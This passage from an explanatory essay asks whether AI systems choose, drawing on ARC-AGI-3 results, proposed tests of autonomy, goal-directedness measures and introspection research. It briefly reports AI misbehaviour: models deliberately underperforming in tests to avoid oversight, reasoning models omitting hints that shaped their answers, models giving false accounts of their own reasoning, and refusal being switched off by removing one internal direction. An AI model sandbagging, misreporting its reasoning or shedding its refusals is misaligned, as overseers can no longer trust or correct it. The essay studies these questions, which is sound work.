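This weakens the claim that a transformer can't choose because it lacks the right modules. If choosing consists of running some algorithm, then some transformer could do it in writing. It could list its options, work out where each leads and compare them, as the chess program does, or it could go through DACva's cycle one stage at a time. A network can imitate an arrangement of parts that it doesn't have, much as a laptop can imitate an old games console. Anyone who still objects only that the modules are missing would have to explain why carrying out the same steps in writing isn't enough.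 The argument doesn't count against the view that choosing requires a metabolism, because imitating a metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

### What training can find

The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal say their results don't show that training will find them.

Suppose a problem takes ten written steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer. The model will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If the problem takes 30 steps, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts. Parameters that solve the problem exist in both cases, but in the second, training will hardly ever produce a success to reinforce. Engineers can partly solve this by starting with short problems or rewarding correct steps along the way.

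Training has already given models some abilities that seemed to depend on a scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, describes some of this history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In its first test, from 2019, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Larger pretrained models made little progress on this test. Models that reason in writing before answering did much better, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. At first, users had to prompt models to write out their steps, but OpenAI later trained its models to do it without being asked.

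The report also describes a limit on present reasoning models, which can automate a subject only if they already have enough knowledge of it and something can check exactly whether an answer is right. It is hard to see what could check whether an aim is worth having, and a company that wrote such a check would be supplying the aim. Training that relies on exact checks is therefore much better suited to making a model good at reaching goals than to giving it goals of its own, though a model may also pick up goals nobody intended.

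### Does a planner need a separate world model?

In LeCun's design, the world model is a separate part. But a theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that any agent that is capable enough will have a world model, whatever its architecture.

The theorem is about an agent that can see the complete state of its surroundings, where what happens next depends only on that state and on what the agent does. Suppose the agent is given many different goals, including long sequences of steps, and its chance of achieving each one is within a fixed margin of the best possible chance. Then we can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result just from what the agent does across those goals.

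For example, suppose a robot has a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We ask it to push the door ten times, but first it must press a green button if it is aiming for more than six openings, or a red one if it is aiming for six or fewer. It succeeds if the result matches the button. A competent robot presses green, because more than six openings is the more likely result. If we repeat the request with seven as the threshold, it presses red. So we can tell just from the buttons it presses that it treats the door as opening about seven times in ten. With a hundred pushes we would get a finer estimate. A robot whose behaviour didn't reflect how often the door opens would press the wrong button too often to count as competent.

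The variety of goals is essential. If the robot only had to get through the door once, it would need to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not that pushing works 70% of the time.

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and that nothing is hidden from it, which is rarely true of real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and extends the result to somewhat less capable agents.

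The theorem implies that a transformer competent at enough long and varied tasks would have information about the results of its actions, even without a module built for that. This weakens one reason for wanting a new architecture. But the theorem doesn't show that any transformer will become that competent. Someone who thinks language models can't learn how the world works could accept the theorem and conclude that these models will never be general agents.

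The theorem also doesn't show that a competent agent chooses. Richens and colleagues mean that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. The imaginary book that lists a move for every chess position never compares two moves, and a similar book listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. The agent's goals also come from outside, as part of its input.

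### A game without instructions

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, seems closer to the question of choice, because the player has to work out what the goal is. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but isn't told what any of these does. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing games. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

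The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level, a model that takes 20 gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets a hundredth. Later levels count more. OpenAI estimates that the human testers averaged 48% on the public games.

| 2026 | Model | What it could use from earlier moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
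| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its own replies | Private | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official setup | Private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Recent moves and short notes | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning, and summaries of older material | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes that it chose to keep | Private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning, and summaries of older material | Private | 99.9% |

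The best result at the launch in March was 0.50%. The private games are harder than the public ones, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. By October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reported that well-designed scaffolds, or "harnesses", had also reached the ceiling on the public games.

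This happened faster than many people expected. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success at the games would take "new AI capabilities", including the ability to acquire goals. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) said that even systems that did well on fixed puzzles could not learn autonomously. Six months later, one model had an almost perfect score.

### How much was the model and how much the memory?

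We can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI gave Astra a new architecture, so their rise since March doesn't prove that the old one was enough. The comparisons between two setups of the same model are more useful, because only the software around the network changes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what had gone wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves, with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves.

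OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarised older material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much. The model had therefore failed to learn over a whole game at least partly because it lacked memory, and the fix required no change to the network.

Memory is only part of the explanation, though. With the same kinds of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. So the headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The article does point out that, oddly, Astra still scored 96.7% with the second kind of memory when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far more than the 62.7% it scored at maximum effort with notes alone. Saved reasoning can hardly explain that, so the summaries may matter more, but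 ARC Prize doesn't separate the two effects.

It also matters whether a scaffold supplies memory or the solution. Researchers built one harness around a few of the public games, having worked out much of the strategy themselves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the harness helped only where that strategy applied. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to software made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

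A company can also prepare a model for a test through training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On a separate, private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous model than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than that model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are what one would expect if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games similar to ARC-AGI-3, but they don't show that it did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still.

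### Finding a goal and having one

*ARC-AGI-3* defines goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions, partly from the agent's "own intrinsic drive". ARC Prize (2026) describes the games as rewarding the ability to "set your own goals". These descriptions make the test sound more like a test of autonomy than it is. The official prompt includes the line "Your goal is to win", and each game's designer has already decided what counts as winning, so the model has to discover somebody else's goal. Doing so is impressive, but a model could do it perfectly without having any goals of its own.

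The results are better evidence of choice in the modest sense. In one test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a way through, then added programs to handle fights and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. Its tools across the games included planners and search algorithms. A program that searches a maze typically compares paths by whether they reach the exit. So when Astra acts on such a program's output, the system as a whole chooses much as the chess program does, except that here the AI wrote the search program.

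When it had no such tools, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up. The notes included ordered lists of changes to the pieces on the screen, which show that it planned several moves ahead but not that it considered another plan and rejected it.

### Learning from the results of one's own actions

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI depends too heavily on human examples. They say a system can't get far beyond human knowledge by imitating it, and should learn mostly from the results of its own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by attempting proofs that a program checked.

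They want agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to get their rewards from measurements of the world. Suppose an assistant gives a man fitness advice. If he rates it on the spot, he can only judge whether it sounds sensible, but a reward based on his resting heart rate over the following year would reflect whether it worked.

This would be a big change, but mostly in the training signal and in how long the learning lasts. The argument supports the pretraining claim, that more text alone won't be enough, more strongly than it supports the architecture claim. It also leaves people in charge of the goals. In the fitness example, the man decides he wants to be fitter, and the assistant uses the measurements to judge how well it is serving that aim.

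In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models have no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the outside world and the model gets no feedback from the world on whether it said the right thing. If he is right, a model has no basis for choosing one option over another. But his argument is most convincing for pretraining, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for solving a problem. Patel gave mathematics as an example. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of calculation, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the world responds to its actions.

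ARC-AGI-3 fits Sutton's description better than mathematics does, because a player can find out what a key does only by pressing it. Astra's success is therefore some evidence against him. But the games are small and always respond to a move the same way, and whatever Astra learned went into its notes, not its parameters.

Patel later wrote that imitation and learning from experience work well together. A network that started from nothing would almost never solve a hard problem by luck, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reward. Pretraining on human work makes the first successes common enough for learning to begin. On this view, today's models can learn from experience without new methods, though Patel thinks their inability to keep learning on the job is a serious weakness.

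### General intelligence is a separate question

Most arguments about whether scaling is enough are about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do or learn anything a person can. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet once called language models a dead end for general intelligence and said OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years.

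Others expect present methods to keep working. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that even without better algorithms, the existing ones could automate office work if companies collected enough of the right data. The results on ARC-AGI-3 give this side some support, although ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the benchmark's games have fixed goals and a narrow format. The survey is hard to compare with these results because it came before them, and because "current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or could include reinforcement learning and scaffolds.

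We can't learn much about choice from either side's forecast. A chess program chooses in the modest sense, though it can only play chess. A machine could do every job a person can and still take all its goals from its owner. So someone could agree with the 76% and still think present agents choose, or expect general intelligence next year and doubt that it will have any autonomy.

### Memory that lasts

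Someone who plays several ARC-AGI-3 games can carry what she learns from one to the next, and may still remember it years later. A system that keeps gaining knowledge during use without losing what it already had is capable of *continual learning*. In 2026, AI agents mostly approximate this with stored text. When a long task fills the model's context window, the software replaces older material with a summary, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Other software keeps files that an agent can reread weeks later, such as the files in which the OpenLife agents described themselves.

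Stored text has drawbacks. A summary may leave out a detail that later matters, and the model has to reread its notes each time it needs them. Some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is also hard to write down, and reading instructions doesn't replace practice.

Developers could instead keep adjusting the parameters while people use the model, but the same parameters serve many purposes, so a change that helps with a new task can damage performance on an old one. For instance, a network that has learned French and then trains only on Italian will usually get worse at French. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A company would also find it hard to vouch for a model that had changed since it was tested.

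Even so, temporarily changing a model's parameters already works. The team that came first in the 2025 ARC Prize competition used *test-time training*, in which a program continues to train a model on the puzzle it has to solve. Typically, the program makes extra examples by rotating the puzzle's grids or changing their colours, then trains the model on them briefly before it answers. The winning team reached 24% on the second version of the test with a model of only 4 billion parameters. So a model's parameters can change while people use it, and this doesn't necessarily require a new architecture.

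Making such changes last without causing forgetting may be harder, and some researchers would alter the network to do it. Researchers at Google, for example, have proposed Titans, a design with a memory module whose parameters change as it reads, and change more when the material is surprising. If only a design like this could remember things well enough for years, and choosing required such a memory, then a machine that chooses would need a new architecture.

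Choice in the modest sense requires very little memory, since a chess program can erase each game as soon as it ends. Autonomy probably requires more. The farmer's daughter who decided to teach had thirty years of experience to weigh against what her parents wanted. A model that learned continually would also have a history, and could develop from it an aim that no designer had chosen. But if the model kept learning from its users' ratings, that aim might just be to get good ratings.

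## How could anyone test whether a machine made a choice?

Suppose a shop has a language model answer its email, with a rule against giving out customers' addresses. A man writes to ask where one of the customers lives, and the assistant politely refuses. Two different versions of the assistant could send him this same email. In one, the model drafts a reply that includes the address, and a separate program detects the address and sends a standard refusal instead. In the other, the model weighs the rule against its aim of helping the man and gives the rule priority.

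The Brighter Side of News uses this contrast, between a filter and a process that weighs a rule against other priorities, to explain how Verschure wants to test machines. The filter only selects, as a thermostat does, while an assistant that does the weighing chooses in the modest sense.

A harder email might distinguish the two assistants. If an ambulance crew writes that the customer has collapsed and they need her address, the weighing assistant may well give it to them, while the filter will block it. But if a programmer added an exception for emergencies to the filter, the two would agree again. No finite list of emails can rule out a filter, because someone could always write one that gives the same replies as the weighing assistant. A longer list would require a more contrived filter, though, which is some evidence against it.

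The test that Turing proposed in 1950 has the same weakness. A machine passes if people who question it in writing can't tell it from a person. The Brighter Side of News mentions a 2026 paper in which three AI systems, with suitable prompting, conversed so well that people identified the human no better than chance. That result doesn't show whether the systems weigh options.

### Changing a part and predicting the result

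Verschure proposes a set of tests called ESRA, short for the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy. RUVID presents it as an alternative to Turing's test that examines the mechanisms behind a machine's behaviour. For each of his six capacities, a tester would do roughly the following:

1. Find the internal quantity that is supposed to produce the decision.
2. Alter it, having predicted how the decision will change.
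3. Check that the quantity moved and that the decision then shifted as predicted.

Suppose the weighing assistant gives the rule a weight of 5, helping the man a weight of 2 and helping the ambulance crew a weight of 8, so it refuses the man and helps the crew. If researchers triple the weight on helping, the weight for the man rises to 6, and the assistant should give him the address. The same change might make the filtering assistant's draft friendlier, but the filter would still block it. If the researchers instead switch the filter off, the filtering assistant should give the address to anyone who asks.

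The researchers would also have to check that they hadn't just damaged the model, since a damaged model might give out an address because it could no longer process the question correctly. They could make an equally large change to an unrelated part of the model and see whether that has the same effect.

Verschure insists on altering things because we often can't tell what causes what just by watching. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Likewise, a state inside the assistant that always accompanies a refusal may not help cause it.

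Under ESRA, a system is presumed to have no autonomy until tests show otherwise, one capacity at a time. If a system performs well but the predicted internal change doesn't occur, Verschure calls the performance mimicry and counts it as confirming that presumption. This conclusion is too strong because the predictions come from his own design, DACva, and a machine that weighed its options by some other mechanism would also fail to show the change. A failed prediction might mean that the machine doesn't choose, or that the theory of how choosing works is wrong.

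He would also fail some machines that choose in the modest sense. In his example, a system that runs a maze flawlessly still fails ESRA, because its decisions aren't driven by a need or by a conflict between approaching and avoiding. The chess program would presumably fail for the same reason, even though it compares its moves.

### When nobody can look inside

Companies rarely let outsiders alter their models, so Verschure describes two ways of running ESRA. In the *white-box* version, testers directly change internal quantities, such as the weight the shop's assistant gives to helping. In the *black-box* version, they can only change the situation. For example, they can send the assistant a desperate email that should make helping matter more, and see whether it hesitates or gives way. The black-box result is less certain, because a filter with an exception for desperate emails might also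 give way.

If the testers can't observe the relevant mechanism closely enough, they record the capacity as "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a fail. This is sensible, because someone who can't look inside the shop's assistant can't tell from its good behaviour whether it weighs the rule. Verschure adds that if a system can't undergo a white-box audit, nobody can show that it has the capacities that accountability requires, so its designer stays accountable.

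Based on his theory, he predicts that an AI system whose developers supplied its norms would match a person's behaviour in following norms and keeping commitments. Both capacities would still count as not identified, because the good behaviour could be due to the supplied rules. He also predicts that the system would score at the bottom on drive, leeway and ownership.

ESRA is still a proposal, and according to Verschure, no system has yet gone through the full set of tests. He first applied the black-box version to what he calls the "agentic-exploitation incidents of mid-2026". By his own rules, a black-box test can give only wide bounds on what the agents were doing.

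A separate set of tests for safety, ESRA-S, checks whether people can stop the system, whether it has some norms it can never break and whether auditors can inspect its model. The shop's filter counts towards safety but adds nothing to the assistant's autonomy. The owner may well prefer it to a rule with a weight of 5, because a stalker's persuasive arguments can outweigh the rule but have no effect on the filter.

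### A switch for refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues did something close to the shop experiment on 13 openly available chat models. For each model, they compared its average internal state on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones to get a single pattern of activity. Removing the pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

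The experiment identifies a cause of refusal but not what leads up to it. The result fits a filter inside the network, but it also fits the weighing assistant, which must end up in some state that leads it to refuse and would hand over the address if that state were removed. To find out whether a model weighs a rule against other aims, researchers would have to change the strength of those aims without directly altering the refusal pattern. If the pattern weakened gradually as the aim of helping grew stronger, that would be decent evidence of weighing.

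### How much does assuming a goal help?

A different approach measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one such measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It compares a prediction that assumes the system acts at random with one that assumes it pursues a particular goal but makes some mistakes.

Suppose an animal chooses between two bowls, one of which contains food, and takes the food 80% of the time. Someone who assumes it acts at random gives each bowl a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes it wants food can give the full bowl a higher probability, $q$. As in pretraining, we score a prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average advantage of assuming the goal is

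$$0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1-q) - \ln 0.5$$

This is largest when $q$ is 0.8. The first two terms then add up to about −0.50, and subtracting ln 0.5, which is −0.69, gives 0.19. The result is in *nats*, the unit of information when using natural logarithms. An animal that always takes the food scores 0.69 nats, and one that takes it half the time scores 0.

With more than two options, we have to decide how the predictor should treat mistakes. For each level of success, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it. (Randomness here means entropy, hence the name.) For a single decision among $n$ options, the score for a goal $U$ is

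$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi'(a) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the system's actual probabilities of taking each action $a$, and $\pi'$ ranges over those most random ways of pursuing $U$. If one of four bowls contains food and the animal finds it 80% of the time, the predictor divides the other 20% equally among the three empty bowls.

| How often the animal takes the food | Score with two bowls | Score with four bowls |
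|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The scores are higher with four bowls because success is less likely to be an accident. For the same reason, we shouldn't compare scores from tasks with different numbers of options without adjusting them.

Given two bowls, an animal that picks the one with food only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because consistently avoiding food is as predictable as consistently approaching it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

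We can't tell from a high score whose goal it is. Imagine that a researcher steers a rat by remote control, through electrodes in its brain, and presses the correct button 80% of the time. The rat scores 0.19 nats, the same score it would get if it were hungry and finding its own way. Now suppose both versions of the shop's assistant refuse every ordinary request. If we count disclosing and refusing as their two options, both score 0.69 for the goal of keeping addresses private. But the goal might belong to the shop's owner, and the assistant might never have compared the options.

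Even counting those as options is an assumption that the measure can't test. A heavy door that always swings shut scores 0.69 for the goal of being closed if we list "open" and "closed" as things it could do.

### Using what it can do

A system might also do badly at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define a model's goal-directedness as the extent to which it uses its capabilities towards the goal it has been given.

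The method is to test separately each ability that a task requires, predict how well the model would do if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with its actual performance. Suppose a model has to find the heaviest of several parcels with unreliable scales and, when asked, can weigh a parcel ten times and average the results. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and using these abilities fully would raise that to 90%. If the model weighs each parcel only once and succeeds 55% of the time, it has achieved half of the possible improvement over guessing.

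Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those were the leading models of early 2025, so the result may not hold for the agents of late 2026. OpenAI's agents were persistent when they attacked Hugging Face.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the model might be careless or might be pursuing a goal other than the assigned one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns, for example, of models that deliberately underperform in tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Conversely, a model with a different goal may behave helpfully because being helpful serves that goal.

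For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests an agent's behaviour and also examines the model's internal states. The agent had to cross a grid to reach a target square, and the researchers could read a rough map of the grid, including the target, from its internal state. This is better evidence of a goal than success alone. But the agent may not use that map, so the next step would be to change the target's position in the map and see whether the agent changes course.

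### Asking the assistant why

Asking the shop's assistant why it refused would be much easier, but its answer could be false. It might say that it had considered the man's request but thought the customer's privacy mattered more. That can't be true in the filtering version, where the model had drafted a reply containing the address and may have no information about the filter.

In the 2025 study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning rhymes, Anthropic's researchers also found it giving this kind of inaccurate account. They asked it to add 36 and 59. One set of features in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the units and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned that explanation from people's explanations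 of addition, although it had learned to add in a different way.

Reading a reasoning model's written steps may not reveal what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39%.

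We could test the shop's assistant in the same way by adding "Dr" to the man's name. If the assistant gives out addresses only to people with a title, but always writes that the request seemed urgent, its stated reason is at best incomplete.

A model might leave one influence out of its written reasoning and still rely on most of what it writes. To test that reliance more directly, Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on what they had written. If that pattern still holds, scaling up makes it harder to tell from a transcript how a model reached a decision, at least when the problem is easy for it.

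Written reasoning may matter more on harder problems. A model that follows the five cups through a long list of swaps by writing down each position probably needs that writing to reach its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a difference of this kind in two large open models. On easy questions that mostly required recall, researchers could often read the final answer from the model's internal state long before the written reasoning reached it. On difficult questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote.

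The agent in METR's report decided against a risky experiment after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping. Researchers could change the estimate in the agent's reasoning to 60%, leave everything else the same, and let it continue. If it still declined, the estimate probably wasn't the reason for its original decision.

### Planting a thought

All of these experiments test whether a model's explanation matches the cause of its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked the narrower question of whether a model can notice what is going on inside it. He needed to know what was going on to answer this, so he inserted something into the model himself.

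He first recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation, told the model he might be planting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one. In a successful trial, the model wrote that it noticed a thought about loudness or shouting. It wrote this before the planted concept had influenced any of its earlier text, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from that text.

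Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and only when he added the pattern at the best place in the network and at the right strength. If the pattern was too weak, the model missed it, and if it was too strong, the model tended to produce nonsense. It very rarely claimed to notice a thought when he had planted none. So the ability seems real but unreliable.

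Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing choice. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in its internal state from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. It seems to have judged whether it intended the word partly by checking its earlier internal state. That is a sensible method, but planting a concept in that state can fool the model.

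People can also give false accounts of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had picked the face they had rejected. They had still chosen a face, so a false report is weak evidence against choice. The experiment also gives reason not to trust a report just because it sounds true.

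Verschure builds a comparison of this kind into his measure of experiential ownership. It combines an intention error, which is how far the agent's progress towards its goal departs from what it projected, with a control error, which is how far the action's detailed results depart from its prediction:

$$\rho = (1-\kappa)\, q_{\text{intention}} + \kappa\, q_{\text{control}}$$

Each $q$ is 1 while the error stays within the agent's usual tolerance, and falls to 0.5 when the error is twice that. The weight $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the number of steps left to the goal. Suppose a woman's hand moves towards a cup as she intended, but with a control error twice her usual tolerance. With four steps left, her ownership score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88. With one step left, it is 0.5.

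As support, Verschure cites experiments with people recovering from strokes. When researchers enhanced the movements of a patient's weaker arm to match what the patient was trying to do, patients still took the movements to be their own and began to use the arm more. A program could compute this score too. The score would show whether the program tracks the difference between its plans and the results, but Verschure leaves open what, if anything, that feels like.

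Two papers from 2026 suggest that a model can detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had planted a concept in it, although its internal state contained a clear signal of one, which faded in the last layers. The model reported planted concepts far more often when it was told accurately how such introspection could work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which studied other open models, found that the ability to detect planted concepts came from training after pretraining. Making a model less inclined to refuse requests also improved its detection, so some denials may come from a trained reluctance to make claims about itself.

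None of this yet lets us check the assistant's explanation by asking it, because noticing a single strong, artificial pattern is much simpler than noticing that privacy outweighed helpfulness. A better experiment would artificially set how much weight the model gives each consideration, making privacy stronger in some trials and helpfulness stronger in others, and then test whether the model's explanation correctly identified which one had decided the outcome.

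### Whose goal was it?

With enough access, researchers could find out that the shop's assistant represents both options and compares them, and that the rule affects the result. They would still not know whether keeping addresses private was one of the assistant's own goals.

Researchers could delete a rule from an assistant's prompt and see whether it still refuses requests the rule forbids. If it does, the goal behind the refusal no longer depends on the prompt, but it may have come from the company's training. They could also give the assistant good arguments against the rule and see whether it changes its mind. If it drops the rule, it might be reconsidering its values or just giving in to the user.

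Choice is hard to test for partly because most tests assign a goal, which leaves the machine little room to show any other. Verschure similarly complains that scientists who experiment on people set simple tasks precisely to suppress the deviation that freedom requires. OpenLife avoids this problem by running agents without assigned tasks. But if an agent takes up a hobby, we still have to decide whether the hobby is its own or came from the training text.

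The larger difficulty is that people disagree about what the test should detect, and better instruments won't settle that. Someone who thinks a goal is the system's own if it survives reflection will want to see the assistant reconsider the rule. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) holds that an autonomous agent needs both organisational closure and a goal that it embodies, and that only organisms have so far shown both. On this view, the assistant's ability to argue about privacy would be irrelevant.

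It may therefore be more useful to report the requirements separately than to give one verdict. Chadderdon's *Assessing Machine Volition* proposes an ordinal scale, which ranks machines and living things without measuring how far apart they are. On a single scale, a bacterium, which keeps itself alive, has to go above or below a chess program, which compares its moves. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* avoids this problem by describing each system with a profile that includes its goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. The table similarly separates the requirements in the debate about choice.

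| Requirement | Test that bears on it | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Disrupt the part that generates options and see whether the options narrow, as in Verschure's proposal | Whether the system compares the options |
| Control | Change the system's aim and see whether its action changes to match. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives weaker evidence, from behaviour alone | Where the aim came from |
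| Reasons | Strengthen or weaken a consideration inside the model, or edit its written reasoning, and see whether the decision changes | Whether the system recognises the reason as a reason |
| Goals of its own | No agreed test | People disagree about what would count as a pass |
| Self-maintenance | Damage a part, or withdraw outside help, and see whether the system rebuilds itself | Whether choosing requires self-maintenance |
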